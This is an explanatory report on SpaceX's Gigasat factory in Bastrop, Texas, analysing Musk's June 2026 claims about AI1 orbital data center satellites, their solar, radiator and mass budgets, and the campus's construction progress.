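# SpaceX's Gigasat factory and the mass production of orbital data center satellites

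## What is Gigasat, and what did SpaceX say it would do?

Gigasat is a manufacturing campus that SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company, is building in Bastrop, Texas, about 30 miles east of Austin. Its main product will be a new kind of satellite that carries computers for artificial intelligence. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder and chief executive, presented the campus in a video on June 8, 2026, along with a draft design for the first such satellite, AI1. Musk said SpaceX aims to be adding computing power in space at a rate of about one gigawatt a year by the end of 2027. SpaceX already makes ground terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, at Bastrop and plans to continue.

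### Why put a data center in orbit

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. An orbital data center does the same work aboard satellites. Solar panels supply the electricity, radiators shed the heat into space, and lasers send the results to the Starlink network, which relays them to the ground. One AI1 satellite would hold about as much computing hardware as a single rack, which is a cabinet of processors. A large data center has thousands of racks, so the plan requires many satellites. SpaceX has filed to deploy up to one million of them, Quartz reported.

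SpaceX intends the satellites mainly for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer people's requests. Inference is easier to divide among separate machines than training, which needs thousands of processors to work together for weeks.

SpaceX's argument for putting data centers in orbit is mostly about electricity. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock market listing, the company told investors that American electricity generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, while demand from data centers grew much faster. SpaceX's *Roadshow Presentation* (2026) lists 62 gigawatts of demand in 2025 against 49 gigawatts of supply. The two figures come from different outside firms, so the 13-gigawatt shortfall is reliable only to the extent that their definitions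 match. SpaceX also had an incentive to choose figures that showed a large shortfall, because it was selling shares.

A data center on the ground also needs land, a grid connection and cooling equipment. The prospectus gives a benchmark of about two years to bring a 100-megawatt center online on an undeveloped site. But according to the same document, SpaceX brought the first cluster of Colossus, its AI supercomputer, online in 122 days by reusing the shell of an old factory. A determined builder can therefore get around some of the limits on the ground, at least for a while.

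The other half of SpaceX's argument is that a solar array in space collects more than five times as much energy as the same area collects on Earth. This is plausible. Even in a sunny place, a panel on the ground averages perhaps a quarter of its rated output because of night, clouds and low sun. Sunlight above the atmosphere is about a third stronger, and a satellite in the right orbit is almost always in it.

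The continuous power that SpaceX advertises implies a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. A sun-synchronous orbit passes close to both poles, and its plane turns by about one degree a day to match Earth's motion around the Sun, so the satellite crosses any given place at the same local solar time on every pass. If that time is dawn or dusk, the satellite follows the line between day and night and stays in sunlight for nearly the whole year. Other sun-synchronous orbits pass through Earth's shadow on each lap. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit spends up to about a third of its time in shadow and needs a battery for those periods. SpaceX's slides list the large battery among the Starlink parts that an AI satellite could shrink or omit.

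All these figures are in watts. Data center builders use this unit because processors change from year to year, which makes the electricity they draw easier to compare than the number of chips. Power draw also determines the size of nearly everything else, including the power plant and chillers on the ground, or the solar panels and radiators in orbit. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts. According to the prospectus, Colossus and its successor, Colossus II, together provide about one gigawatt of computing power, so the Gigasat goal amounts to putting their equivalent into space every year. Watts don't measure how much computing the hardware does, however, and a gigawatt of newer chips does more work than a gigawatt of older ones.

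### What Musk said on June 8

In the half-hour video, Musk sat inside the existing Bastrop plant with Ian Dahl, a Starlink engineer, and a host, Dan Huot. The fullest record of what they said is a third-party transcript from The Singju Post (2026). It has minor errors, such as crediting the video to an unrelated YouTube show, but the most important passage also appears almost word for word in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026).

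Musk began with the Kardashev scale, a Soviet astronomer's ranking of civilizations by how much energy they harness. He argued that to move up the scale, people must collect solar power in space, which requires three things in great quantity: mass in orbit, solar power with matching radiators, and chips. In his plan, Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket, would carry the mass to orbit. Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla plan in Texas, would supply the chips in the long term. SpaceX would make the solar cells and the satellites in Bastrop.

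The campus would make components as well as assemble satellites. Tom's Hardware lists its planned products as silicon ingots and wafers for solar cells, the finished cells, circuit boards and other electronics, complete AI1 satellites, and Starlink terminals and gateways. The site would also have buildings for satellite development, testing and storage.

Musk introduced AI1 as a draft of a first version, with 150 kilowatts of computing power at peak and solar panels stretching 70 meters from tip to tip. He said that most of the technology already existed for the coming V3 generation of Starlink satellites, and that an AI satellite would be simpler than a Starlink one because it needs no elaborate antennas. Compared with the company's existing work, he did not consider it "a super hard problem". Five days earlier, SpaceX had called orbital computing "an incredibly difficult technical challenge"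 in its prospectus, though one that it believed no other company could meet at scale any time soon. The company's position is that Starlink has already taken it past the hardest part, which partly reconciles the two statements. Still, a footnote in the investor slides said that the AI satellite was in the design stage, and Starlink V3, with which it shares parts, was also still in development.

Late in the video, Huot remarked that many people thought orbital data centers were a decade away. Musk replied with dates, but first told viewers to take them with a grain of salt: "this is not a promise of what we'll do." His best guess was that SpaceX would try to reach, and probably could reach, "roughly an annualized rate of a gigawatt per year" by the end of 2027. He then gave larger figures in more tentative terms.

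| What | By when | How Musk put it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and solar factories at Bastrop running at "some reasonable volume" | End of 2027 | "we expect" |
| 1 gigawatt a year | End of 2027 | "our best guess", "not a promise" |
| 10 gigawatts a year | In two and a half years, so about the end of 2028 | "aspirationally" |
| 100 gigawatts a year | In three and a half years, so about the end of 2029 | "maybe" |
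| 1,000 gigawatts (a terawatt) a year | No date | Depends on progress in chipmaking |

Nothing in the table is a commitment. The firmest statement, about the factories, gives no quantity, so a few satellites a week might count as a reasonable volume. Musk gave a date for the gigawatt but explicitly declined to promise it. The tenfold increases after that are hopes. In its prospectus, SpaceX also names 100 gigawatts a year as a goal, but it omits Musk's date and warns that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine."

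An "annualized rate" is the output of a short period multiplied up to a full year. If SpaceX made a twelfth of a gigawatt of satellites, about 83 megawatts, in December 2027, it would have reached an annualized rate of one gigawatt, even if it had made almost none before. The goal is therefore much easier than having a gigawatt in orbit by that date, which is how Tom's Hardware paraphrased it just before quoting the actual wording.

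It is less clear whether the rate refers to satellites built or satellites launched. Musk spoke of "space AI compute" and described the later 10 gigawatts as going "to space", which suggests launches. Yet in the prospectus SpaceX expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". Quartz, citing Reuters and its two sources, reported that investors had heard of a late-2027 target for the first orbital demonstrations, which are meant to prove that the technology works before any paying service begins. It would be hard to fit both a handful of test satellites and a gigawatt-a-year launch rate into the same few months. On its *STARMIND* page, named after the brand it has since given its AI satellites, SpaceX says Gigasat will enable production and deployment of thousands of satellites "starting as soon as late 2027", but it doesn't say when it expects to reach the thousands.

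The most charitable reading that reconciles these statements is that the gigawatt is a production rate and most launches would follow in 2028. It is also the reading we can use to judge a factory. But it is an interpretation, and if Musk meant launches, the goal is harder to meet.

### What the 11 million square feet refers to

The most widely repeated figure from the presentation was the size of the campus, 11 million square feet, which many accounts gave as the size of a factory. Tom's Hardware described an 11-million-square-foot facility, and Miami Herald's *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* said the site "will span" that much. The Real Deal's *Musk’s SpaceX eyes 11M sf “Gigasat” factory in Bastrop County* (2026) compared it with Tesla's nearby car plant, which is about a million square feet smaller.

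SpaceX's own claim was more modest. Quartz reported that the company owns or has under contract more than 1,000 acres at Bastrop, and that this land "could ultimately support" upward of 11 million square feet of manufacturing space. That figure is the site's potential capacity, spread over many buildings, and SpaceX did not yet own all of the land. A thousand acres is about 43.6 million square feet, so single-story buildings with 11 million square feet of floor would cover roughly a quarter of it, an ordinary density for an industrial park. The figure is plausible as an estimate of what the land could hold, but it is a poor guide to what SpaceX had built, or had decided to build by any particular date.

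The existing Bastrop plant was about a tenth as large. In March, The Real Deal's *SpaceX’s Bastrop factory ballooning, as Musk tightens grip east of Austin* (2026) reported that the plant covered roughly 1.1 million square feet and that an expansion under way could take it to about 1.6 million. In the video, Musk said that the solar factory was already under construction and that work on the AI satellite building would begin "soon". So in June 2026, work had not started on the building most central to the goal, where workers would assemble the satellites.

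The gigawatt goal does not depend on the full 11 million square feet. Musk never said how much floor space the first gigawatt a year would need, and the larger campus makes more sense as room for the tenfold increases after that.

### Four days before the listing

SpaceX released the video on a Monday, and its shares began trading that Friday, June 12. The offering was meant to raise $75 billion at $135 a share, and the company had told investors it would spend part of the money on AI computing infrastructure. Reuters' *Ahead of SpaceX IPO, Musk says AI satellites will use mostly existing technology* (2026) noted that investors were already scrutinizing the orbital plans, which were central to the company's account of its future growth. A second Miami Herald article treated the presentation as an argument to those investors that they were buying a company that could find power for the AI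 industry.

One commenter under the Tom's Hardware article called the plan "little more than hype, right before SpaceX's big IPO," but the article itself considered a 2027 production start credible because solar arrays and satellite bodies are fairly conventional to make. SpaceX's stock still closed its first day at $160, up 19%, in what Fortune (2026) called a crucial test of whether the world would buy Musk's new vision.

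The suspicion is partly reasonable, because Musk had an obvious interest in a dramatic presentation that week, and headlining 11 million square feet rather than 1.6 million fits that interest. But SpaceX did not invent the project for the occasion. Companies don't usually draw up floor plans for a county office just to impress shareholders, and on May 21, more than two weeks before the video, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026) described permit filings with Bastrop County for a two-floor solar cell plant.

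The warnings in the prospectus should be discounted too. SpaceX said there that orbital computing involves unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". Securities law requires such warnings, and they also protect the company from later lawsuits, as The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) pointed out when an earlier version of the filing came to light in April. A company sure of success would have printed something similar. Neither the video nor the warnings help much in estimating whether SpaceX can build the satellites on time, which depends on the satellite itself and on what it takes to make one.

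## What is in an AI1 satellite, and what must the factory make for each one?

SpaceX's published specification for AI1 gives a 70-meter span, a height of 20 meters once the satellite unfolds, a 150-kilowatt peak and an average computing load of 120 kilowatts. Tom's Hardware reported that Musk compared the load with that of an Nvidia GB300 rack, which draws about 140 kilowatts on the ground. Ian Dahl, the engineer from the June video, credits the 120-kilowatt average to experience with xAI, the Musk AI company that SpaceX bought in February, in Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026).

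Musk has since announced a larger version, but only the June specification has enough numbers to work out what a factory must make for each satellite.

### The solar array

SpaceX is designing for about 250 watts per square meter of array, so to supply 150 kilowatts the wings need at least 600 square meters of panel, a little more than two tennis courts. Along a 70-meter span, their average depth would be about 8.6 meters.

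Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, so 250 watts per square meter is an efficiency of 18% for the array as a whole. Most satellites use multi-layer cells that convert around 30% of sunlight to electricity. Silicon cells are less efficient but cost far less, and SpaceX intends to make them at Bastrop, starting with the ingots. If it cuts its wafers to the sizes common in the solar industry on the ground, 18 to 21 centimeters across, each satellite needs roughly 14,000 to 18,000 cells. The factory then has to connect the cells, cover them to protect against radiation, mount them on folding panels and test everything.

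The 600 square meters is a minimum. Quartz (2026) gave the array's total rating as 150 kilowatts, the same as the computer's peak draw, which leaves nothing for pumps, lasers or thrusters. At the average load, 30 kilowatts are left over. So either a battery supplies extra power at peak, or SpaceX must fit a bigger array. Radiation also wears solar cells down, so an array that is just big enough at launch would be too small some years later.

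At the planned altitude of about 600 kilometers, even a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit spends up to 20 minutes of each lap in Earth's shadow for about three months around one solstice. Running the computer through the longest of these periods would take about 40 kilowatt-hours of stored energy, roughly the capacity of a small electric car's battery. Letting the computer idle in shadow instead would reduce its yearly output by a few percent.

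### The radiator

Nearly all the power the processors draw becomes heat, and in a vacuum a satellite can lose heat only as infrared light. AI1 pumps liquid past the chips and through a large folding panel, which radiates the heat away. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) reports a radiator of up to 110 square meters, with redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids. Tech Times gives the same area and a design load of about 1,400 watts per square meter. Multiplying the two figures gives 154 kilowatts, almost exactly the peak load, so they very likely describe the same design.

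The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface radiates:

P = ε σ A T⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvin, which counts degrees Celsius from absolute zero. σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, runs from 0 for a perfect mirror to 1 for a perfect radiator, and a good radiator coating manages about 0.9. The panel radiates from both faces, so A is 220 square meters. To shed 150 kilowatts:

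T⁴ = 150,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220) ≈ 1.34 × 10¹⁰

T ≈ 340 K, or 67 °C

At the average load of 120 kilowatts, the panel's temperature falls to about 322 K (48 °C). The 110 square meters must be the area of one face, because if it included both, the panel would have to run at about 404 K (131 °C) at peak load, which is too hot to cool a processor.

This calculation ignores heat that the panel absorbs. SpaceX plans to keep the panel "knife-edge to the sun", which avoids most of the sunlight, but the panel also absorbs infrared radiation from Earth. Depending on which way the panel faces, this adds roughly 10 to 20 kilowatts and raises the peak temperature by 6 to 11 degrees.

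Heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so the chips must be hotter than the coolant, and the coolant hotter than the panel. Nvidia designs its Rubin racks for use on the ground with cooling water at about 45 °C. AI1's radiator could keep the coolant close to that temperature at average load but not at peak, when the chips would have to run hotter than they do on the ground or slow down. SpaceX can't easily solve this by changing how it runs the satellites. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the temperature that semiconductors can stand among the limits that better operations can manage but not remove.

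SpaceX says that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space", without chillers, towers or fans, and that this cuts the power spent on cooling by an order of magnitude. That may well be right, since a few pumps use little electricity. But it doesn't address engineers' usual objection, which is the weight of the radiator.

The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* At that rate, AI1's radiator alone would weigh more than 11 metric tons. Forethought estimates that carbon-fiber panels with selective coatings could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 420 and 880 kilograms. Nobody has yet flown a radiator that good at this scale. The estimate is also for passive panels, without the pumps, liquid-filled pipes and armor that AI1 has.

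The radiator may be the hardest large part to make. It has to fold for launch, so its coolant lines must either bend or pass through joints that must not leak for years. TechSpot considered ammonia a plausible coolant. It freezes at a lower temperature than water, but at 67 °C it stays liquid only under about 30 atmospheres of pressure. Every panel would need a leak test before it left the factory, and probably another after the vibration tests.

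### The computer

The factory will not make the processors for the first satellites. NVIDIA (2026) announced on August 24 that the first Starmind satellite would use an optimized version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized computer with 72 graphics processors (GPUs) and 36 general-purpose ones. SpaceX says its design will accept computing modules from any supplier, which would let the company finish the rest of the satellite while waiting for chips.

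An NVL72 can't go to orbit as it is. According to Tom's Hardware, the rack must be changed to survive radiation and the shaking of launch, give up its heat to radiators instead of a building's water supply, and work without anyone to service it. A technician on the ground can pull out a failed tray, but a GPU that fails in orbit stays out of use for the rest of the satellite's life. Musk wants to use the orbital form factor in SpaceX's data centers on the ground, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. SpaceX could then find many of the faults in machines that people can still reach.

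Radiation harms chips in several ways. A fast particle can flip a bit in memory, which error-correcting codes usually catch. It can also cause a short circuit that may destroy the chip unless the power cuts out at once. Over the years, the accumulated dose degrades the transistors. A sun-synchronous orbit increases exposure somewhat because it crosses the polar regions, where Earth's magnetic field gives less protection.

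An outside expert told Scientific American that orbital data centers would need either shielding or error-correcting software, and new chips every five to six years. Some shielding is light enough to be practical. A 5-millimeter aluminum skin around something the size of a server rack would weigh about 130 kilograms. It would stop many of the slower particles but not the most energetic ones, so software would have to handle errors caused by the particles that got through. A stray error in an AI model's arithmetic often has no visible effect on the answer, but an error in the code that schedules the work or runs the pumps is more likely to cause problems.

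In the long term, SpaceX plans to make its own chips. TechSpot reported that Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said the first orbital data centers would use Nvidia hardware and later ones would rely on radiation-hardened chips from Terafab. It is unclear how the first generation will withstand radiation. In August, Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026), an item on a retailer's news blog, noted that neither SpaceX nor Nvidia had explained in detail how it had adapted Rubin for orbit.

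### Power electronics, lasers, structure and steering

Modern processors run at around one volt, so 120 kilowatts of them draw more than 100,000 amperes. No satellite could carry cables thick enough to bring that much current in from the solar wings, so the array has to deliver power at a much higher voltage, and converters next to the chips step it down. Higher voltages allow thinner, lighter cables, but in low orbit they also raise the risk of arcs through the thin ionized gas around the satellite. SpaceX plans to make circuit boards at Bastrop, and a good part of those in each satellite would be for power conversion.

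*Orbital Data Centers* (2026) stresses that overhead power, which includes losses here, requires more solar panel to supply it and more radiator to get rid of it. With AI1's figures, each extra kilowatt takes 4 square meters of array and about 0.7 square meters of radiator. If the converters wasted 5% of the peak load, the satellite would need 30 more square meters of array to make up for the loss.

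A satellite is useless if its laser links fail, but they are probably among the easier parts. SpaceX already makes them in quantity for its internet satellites, and the answers to people's questions are small files compared with video.

The structure must fold small enough to share a rocket with dozens of others, hold the satellite together during launch, and then open out to 70 meters. Such a wide, light frame bends and sways when the satellite turns, so motors or thrusters must turn it gently while keeping the array facing the Sun, the radiator edge-on to sunlight and the lasers on target. The satellite also needs propulsion to hold its orbit, avoid debris and bring itself down at the end of its life. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the array travels almost edge-on through the thin atmosphere, which keeps drag low. But debris can come from many directions, and the risk of a hit grows with area. SpaceX's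 redundant coolant loops and shielding are sensible precautions, though both add weight.

### What the satellite weighs

SpaceX has not published AI1's weight, but it gives the satellite's "vehicle efficiency" as 70 kilowatts per ton. It does not specify whether this figure is based on peak or average power. AI1 weighs about 2.1 tons if SpaceX used peak power, or about 1.7 tons if it used the average.

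No published account confirms either reading, but the heavier one is more likely. Engineers usually quote a spacecraft's power at its maximum rating. Basenor also gives 30 to 50 satellites per Starship. Starship is supposed to carry about 100 metric tons, which works out to 2.0 to 3.3 tons per satellite. At 1.7 tons each, it could lift 58. The launch figure is weak evidence, since the rocket may run out of room before it reaches its weight limit.

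Either weight would be remarkably low. AI1 comes to about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, while *Orbital Data Centers* gives "tens of kilograms per delivered kilowatt", and its cost figures imply about 40. A 150-kilowatt satellite at that rate would weigh 6 tons. The two are much closer on area. AI1's array and radiator total about 4,700 square meters per megawatt and *Orbital Data Centers* gives "thousands", so the difference is in how light SpaceX can make each square meter.

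A rough mass budget shows how tight 2.1 tons is. Even a very light array, at one kilogram per square meter, would weigh 600 kilograms. A radiator within Forethought's range would add 420 to 880 kilograms. That leaves between 0.7 and 1.1 tons for the computer, its shielding, the power electronics, the lasers, the frame, the thrusters and their propellant. A ground-based NVL72 rack alone weighs well over a ton. Much of that is steel cabinet and other hardware that a satellite can do without, but SpaceX and Nvidia still have to remove most of the rack's weight.

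One way to save weight is to combine the solar array, computers and radiator in a single panel. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the processors across the back of the solar array, so that the same sheet holds the cells and radiates the heat. Heat then travels only a short distance, and the satellite doesn't need a large deployable radiator. The design is for a 16-megawatt satellite built almost entirely from custom parts, which the paper acknowledges is "a huge undertaking". SpaceX's conventional layout probably weighs more, but it lets separate production lines make and test the wings, radiators and computers before final assembly.

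Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory raised more general doubts in November. Tomaswick (2026) reported in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* that Turyshev thinks companies are basing their business plans on back-of-the-envelope calculations, and that the technology to make orbital data centers profitable is a long way off. The 340-kelvin radiator estimate is one such calculation. It favors SpaceX, but it assumes that the panel has a uniform temperature and that every pump works. The mass has less margin than the temperature, and SpaceX can settle the question of mass only by weighing a finished satellite.

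### The larger version

On July 16, Musk raised AI1's power to about 250 kilowatts at peak, with battery help, and about 160 on average so that it could hold a full Rubin NVL72, according to Basenor. In October, Jin (2026) reported in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that Musk had said each satellite would have more than 250 kilowatts of solar panels, about 20% more than the space station. Musk was replying to a post that put AI1's wingspan at over 75 meters, compared with about 60 for Starlink V3.

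SpaceX was slower to change its own specification, which still had the June figures in mid-August. Working from the same assumptions as before, the two versions compare like this:

| | June specification | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, peak and average | 150 kW, 120 kW | About 250 kW, 160 kW (Jin gives 160–210 kW for the average) |
| Solar array | 150 kW, at least 600 m² | Over 250 kW, so over 1,000 m² |
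| Wingspan | 70 m | Over 75 m |
| Radiator | 110 m² | 110 m², according to Basenor |
| Radiator temperature at average load | 48 °C | 72 °C (at 160 kW) |
| Radiator temperature at sustained peak load | 67 °C | 113 °C |
| Mass at 70 kW of peak power per ton | 2.1 tons | 3.6 tons |

The listed 110-square-meter radiator is too small for continuous operation at full power, because at 113 °C it could not cool the chips. The satellite could run at full power only in very short bursts. At 250 kilowatts, it would produce 90 kilowatts more heat than the panel sheds at the average load, enough to warm a ton of aluminum by about 6 °C a minute. To run at 250 kilowatts continuously and stay at 67 °C, it would need about 183 square meters of radiator, two-thirds more than in June. Either Basenor carried over an old number, or SpaceX has enlarged the power supply without enlarging the cooling to match.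 SpaceX can't finish the tooling for the wings and the radiator until it settles their sizes.

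## What is being built at Bastrop, and how far has it got?

The Bastrop site began as a factory for Starlink terminals, the dishes that customers put on their roofs, and terminals are still its main business. SpaceX is adding the AI satellite work around that plant, one building at a time. The solar cell factory was well under construction in May 2026, but the buildings for growing silicon and assembling satellites were still only planned in June.

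### The terminal factory

On August 31, 2022, SpaceX filed plans with the state for a $43 million shell building at the site, code-named Project Echo. It already had a water quality permit for construction there. The following spring, the Elgin Courier (2023) reported that the building would cover 521,521 square feet and that Starlink would make user terminals there. Production began around November 2023, about 14 months after the filing. By September 2024 the staff had built a million standard kits in ten months, according to a Starlink post reported by Teslarati (2024).

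SpaceX then more than doubled the building. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation records list a 700,000-square-foot addition, scheduled for October 2024 to August 2025, as a closed project. The addition brings the total to 1.2 million square feet, close to the 1.1 million that The Real Deal reported as standing in March 2026. A second filing with the department covers 500,000 square feet of interior work, due to finish in February 2026. A third adds 80,000 square feet of offices, according to Community Impact's *SpaceX poised for $8 million in upgrades in Bastrop* (2025).

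The costs in these filings are poor evidence of what SpaceX spent. The 700,000-square-foot addition is estimated at $8 million, or about $11 a square foot, which wouldn't pay for a factory building, let alone the machines. Texas collects the filings to check access for disabled people, and their areas and dates are more useful than their costs.

SpaceX gives governments much larger figures. In March 2025, Governor Greg Abbott announced a $17.3 million state grant toward a $280 million expansion that was to create more than 400 jobs. In May 2026, Damien Barrera, SpaceX's senior tax manager, told county commissioners that the company would invest another $855 million in next-generation Starlink terminals (Cutshall and Sprague, 2026, *Bastrop*). SpaceX then had more than 1,500 employees in Bastrop and planned to produce more than 10 million kits by the end of the year. The 10 million is presumably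 a running total, since Starlink had only about 10.3 million subscribers in March.

### The campus, line by line

| Production line | Location | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink terminals | Existing plant, about 1.1 million square feet, growing to 1.5 or 1.6 million | In production; more interior work due from September 2026 to autumn 2027 |
| Circuit boards and chip packaging | Expansion of the existing plant | Expansion in progress in March 2026 |
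| Solar cells | New building south of the plant, about 1.1 million square feet | Deep into construction in May 2026 |
| Solar ingots and wafers | Next to the cell factory | Plan only in June 2026 |
| AI satellite assembly | Along FM 1209, the road through the site | Plan only in June 2026, with work to start "soon" |
| Satellite development and testing | No location given | Plan only in June 2026 |
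| Warehousing | Partly with the terminal plant | County reviewing permits for a "Project Echo Solar Warehouse" in March 2026 |

The terminal plant already needs huge numbers of circuit boards, because a Starlink dish is largely a big board covered with small antennas. State officials said the expansion would house North America's largest plant for circuit boards and panel-level packaging, a method of sealing and wiring many chips at once on a large rectangular sheet. Making boards for thousands of satellites a year would add little work for a factory that supplies millions of dishes. But the satellites' power converters carry much higher currents than a dish does, so SpaceX would probably need different boards and some new equipment. The campus would also make gateways, the ground stations that connect Starlink satellites to the internet.

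The testing buildings may be harder to plan than they look. Each satellite has to go through vibration and vacuum tests, and a structure designed to unfold to 70 meters in weightlessness would bend under its own weight if it unfolded on a factory floor. Engineers usually hang such structures from overhead rails or test them a section at a time. SpaceX could thoroughly test the first few satellites and then test only samples, but it will need a tall, long room for the early ones.

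SpaceX plans to build the solar lines first and then the main satellite building, according to TechRadar's *Say hello to Elon Musk's mega new SpaceX facility*. The county records are consistent with that order. The Real Deal reported that crews were clearing land on both sides of the terminal plant in mid-February. By mid-May, Cooke (2026) reported in *SpaceX well into building out 1M sf Bastrop solar cell factory* that the cell factory appeared to be deep into construction and that county officials had confirmed permit filings for 1.1 million square feet. Bloomberg linked the filings to a plan in SpaceX's prospectus to double the size of its Bastrop facility during 2026. The filings match that plan in area, since a second building of 1.1 million square feet would double the first.

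*Where History Pulled the Trigger*, from the jobs site ev.careers, gives the cell factory almost twice that area, about 2 million square feet, also from county paperwork. The building has two floors, so the smaller number may be its footprint and the larger one its total floor area, but nobody has confirmed this.

There is little news of construction after the summer. In August, Jin (2026), in *Тут собирают спутники Starlink* ("Starlink satellites are assembled here"), reported that SpaceX would begin a new phase in September, including remodeled interiors, and finish it in autumn 2027. The headline is wrong, because SpaceX assembles Starlink satellites in Redmond, Washington. Musk described Bastrop that month as the place "where our high-speed internet kits are manufactured," in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*. Jin doesn't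 say what the remodeled space is for. It could be for terminals, or SpaceX could be making room to assemble its first AI satellites before their own building is ready.

As far as public reports show, SpaceX had not started the satellite building by early December, but news coverage can lag well behind the work. The solar factory was far along by the time reporters worked out what it was. If SpaceX did start the satellite building in the second half of 2026, and it took 14 months, as the original terminal plant did from filed plans to production, it would open between September 2027 and February 2028. Musk's schedule would then leave at most four months to reach a rate of a gigawatt a year. SpaceX may go faster because it has more builders on site than it had in 2022, but satellites are harder to make than dishes.

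If built to its full planned size, the campus would be more than ten times as large as Starfactory, SpaceX's Starship plant in South Texas. The expanded terminal plant and the cell factory total about 2.7 million square feet, roughly a quarter the size of Tesla's plant near Austin.

### From silicon to solar wings

The raw material for a silicon solar cell is polysilicon, which chemical plants purify to a few parts per billion or better. SpaceX's list of planned products starts one step later, so it will presumably buy the polysilicon. A gigawatt of panels would take roughly 2,000 tons, about a thousandth of what the world makes in a year. The remaining work has four stages:

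1. **Ingot.** Workers melt the silicon at more than 1,400 °C, touch a small seed crystal to the surface, and draw it slowly upward as it turns. The silicon freezes onto the seed and forms a single crystal that weighs hundreds of kilograms. A trace of another element, such as gallium or phosphorus, sets its electrical properties.
2. **Wafer.** Saws trim the crystal into a block, and diamond-coated wires slice the block into sheets about 0.13 millimeters thick. The cuts turn around a third of the silicon into dust.
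3. **Cell.** Chemical baths roughen the surface so that it reflects less light. Furnaces then add a second trace element to one side, which creates an electric field inside the wafer. When sunlight knocks electrons loose, the field drives them to one side. Machines print metal contacts to collect the current and test every cell under a lamp.
4. **Array.** Machines join the cells into strings, cover them and mount them on the folding panels.

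At 14,000 to 18,000 solar cells per satellite, building one gigawatt a year takes 93 to 120 million cells, or three to four every second around the clock. One or two large production lines in an ordinary cell factory can make that many. The solar industry has less experience mounting cells on panels light enough for orbit. At 250 watts per square meter, a gigawatt of array covers 4 square kilometers, about the area of the whole Bastrop campus. Manufacturers of ground-based panels put their cells behind heavy glass in an aluminum frame, and they have no production line for folding panels that SpaceX could buy.

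### Why SpaceX would make its own cells

SpaceX says in its prospectus that making its own parts lets it avoid "slow, bloated sourcing channels" and change a design in weeks instead of years. It makes about 80% of Starship in-house.

A satellite's solar cells should be thinner than rooftop cells. At 0.13 millimeters, the silicon in AI1's wings would weigh about 180 kilograms, nearly a tenth of the whole satellite. Halving the thickness would save 90 kilograms. It would also help the cells last, because radiation leaves defects that trap electrons, and in a thin cell the electrons travel less far to reach a contact. But thin wafers break more easily in the machines and absorb less red and infrared light. A company that both cuts the wafers and makes the cells can look for the best compromise.

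Silicon wafers with gallium or boron in them generally withstand radiation better than wafers with phosphorus, but makers of solar panels for use on the ground have largely switched to phosphorus because it gives slightly more power there. SpaceX has not said which type it will use. If it wants the older type, it will be buying from a shrinking market. Most of that market is in China, which makes well over nine-tenths of the world's wafers, and American tariffs make Chinese solar products expensive to import.

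Saving money is a weaker reason for SpaceX to make its own solar cells. Ordinary silicon cells are cheap because the industry makes far more than it can sell, and a new American plant is unlikely to beat Chinese prices. SpaceX would also be taking on a manufacturing process in which small impurities ruin whole batches, while trying to start production of a new satellite.

SpaceX can limit this risk by buying from other suppliers. It can buy wafers for the cell factory if the ingot plant is late, or finished cells for the first satellites if the cell factory is late, though those would add some weight. The company started with the cells and left the ingots for later, which suggests that it sees the risk this way. It has no such fallback for final assembly, because no other company makes AI1.

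### Ten gigawatts of cells for one gigawatt of computers

The 10-gigawatt figure comes from permit filings that SpaceX submitted to Bastrop County and Bloomberg obtained. They describe two floors that would each make 5 gigawatts of solar cells a year. Noah Cowles, SpaceX's director of solar production, has publicly confirmed the project, calling it "one of the world's most advanced solar cell factories," but his statement, as quoted in Basenor's *SpaceX Is Building a 10 GW Solar Factory in Bastrop, Texas* (2026), includes no capacity figure. The filings are good evidence of what SpaceX designed, but they don't show how many machines it has ordered. SpaceX could easily equip one floor and leave the other empty for a year or two.

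The solar industry rates cells under standard ground conditions of 1,000 watts of sunlight per square meter and a cell temperature of 25 °C. Sunlight in orbit is 36% stronger, but much of the difference is ultraviolet and infrared light that silicon uses poorly, and cells in orbit run hotter, which lowers their output. As a result, cells rated at 10 gigawatts on the ground would produce 10 or 11 gigawatts in space when new.

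How much of that a gigawatt of computing needs depends on how SpaceX counts the gigawatt:

| How SpaceX counts 1 GW of compute | Solar array needed |
|---|---|
| Peak power, June specification | 1.0 GW |
| Average power, June specification | 1.25 GW |
| Average power, larger version | About 1.6 GW |

Allowing for aging, pumps and rejected cells, a cautious estimate of the solar cells needed would be 2 gigawatts a year, or 40% of one floor's capacity. The cell factory could therefore start with low yields and half its machines missing and still supply enough for the goal. Solar cells have by far the most room for error of anything SpaceX plans to make in Bastrop.

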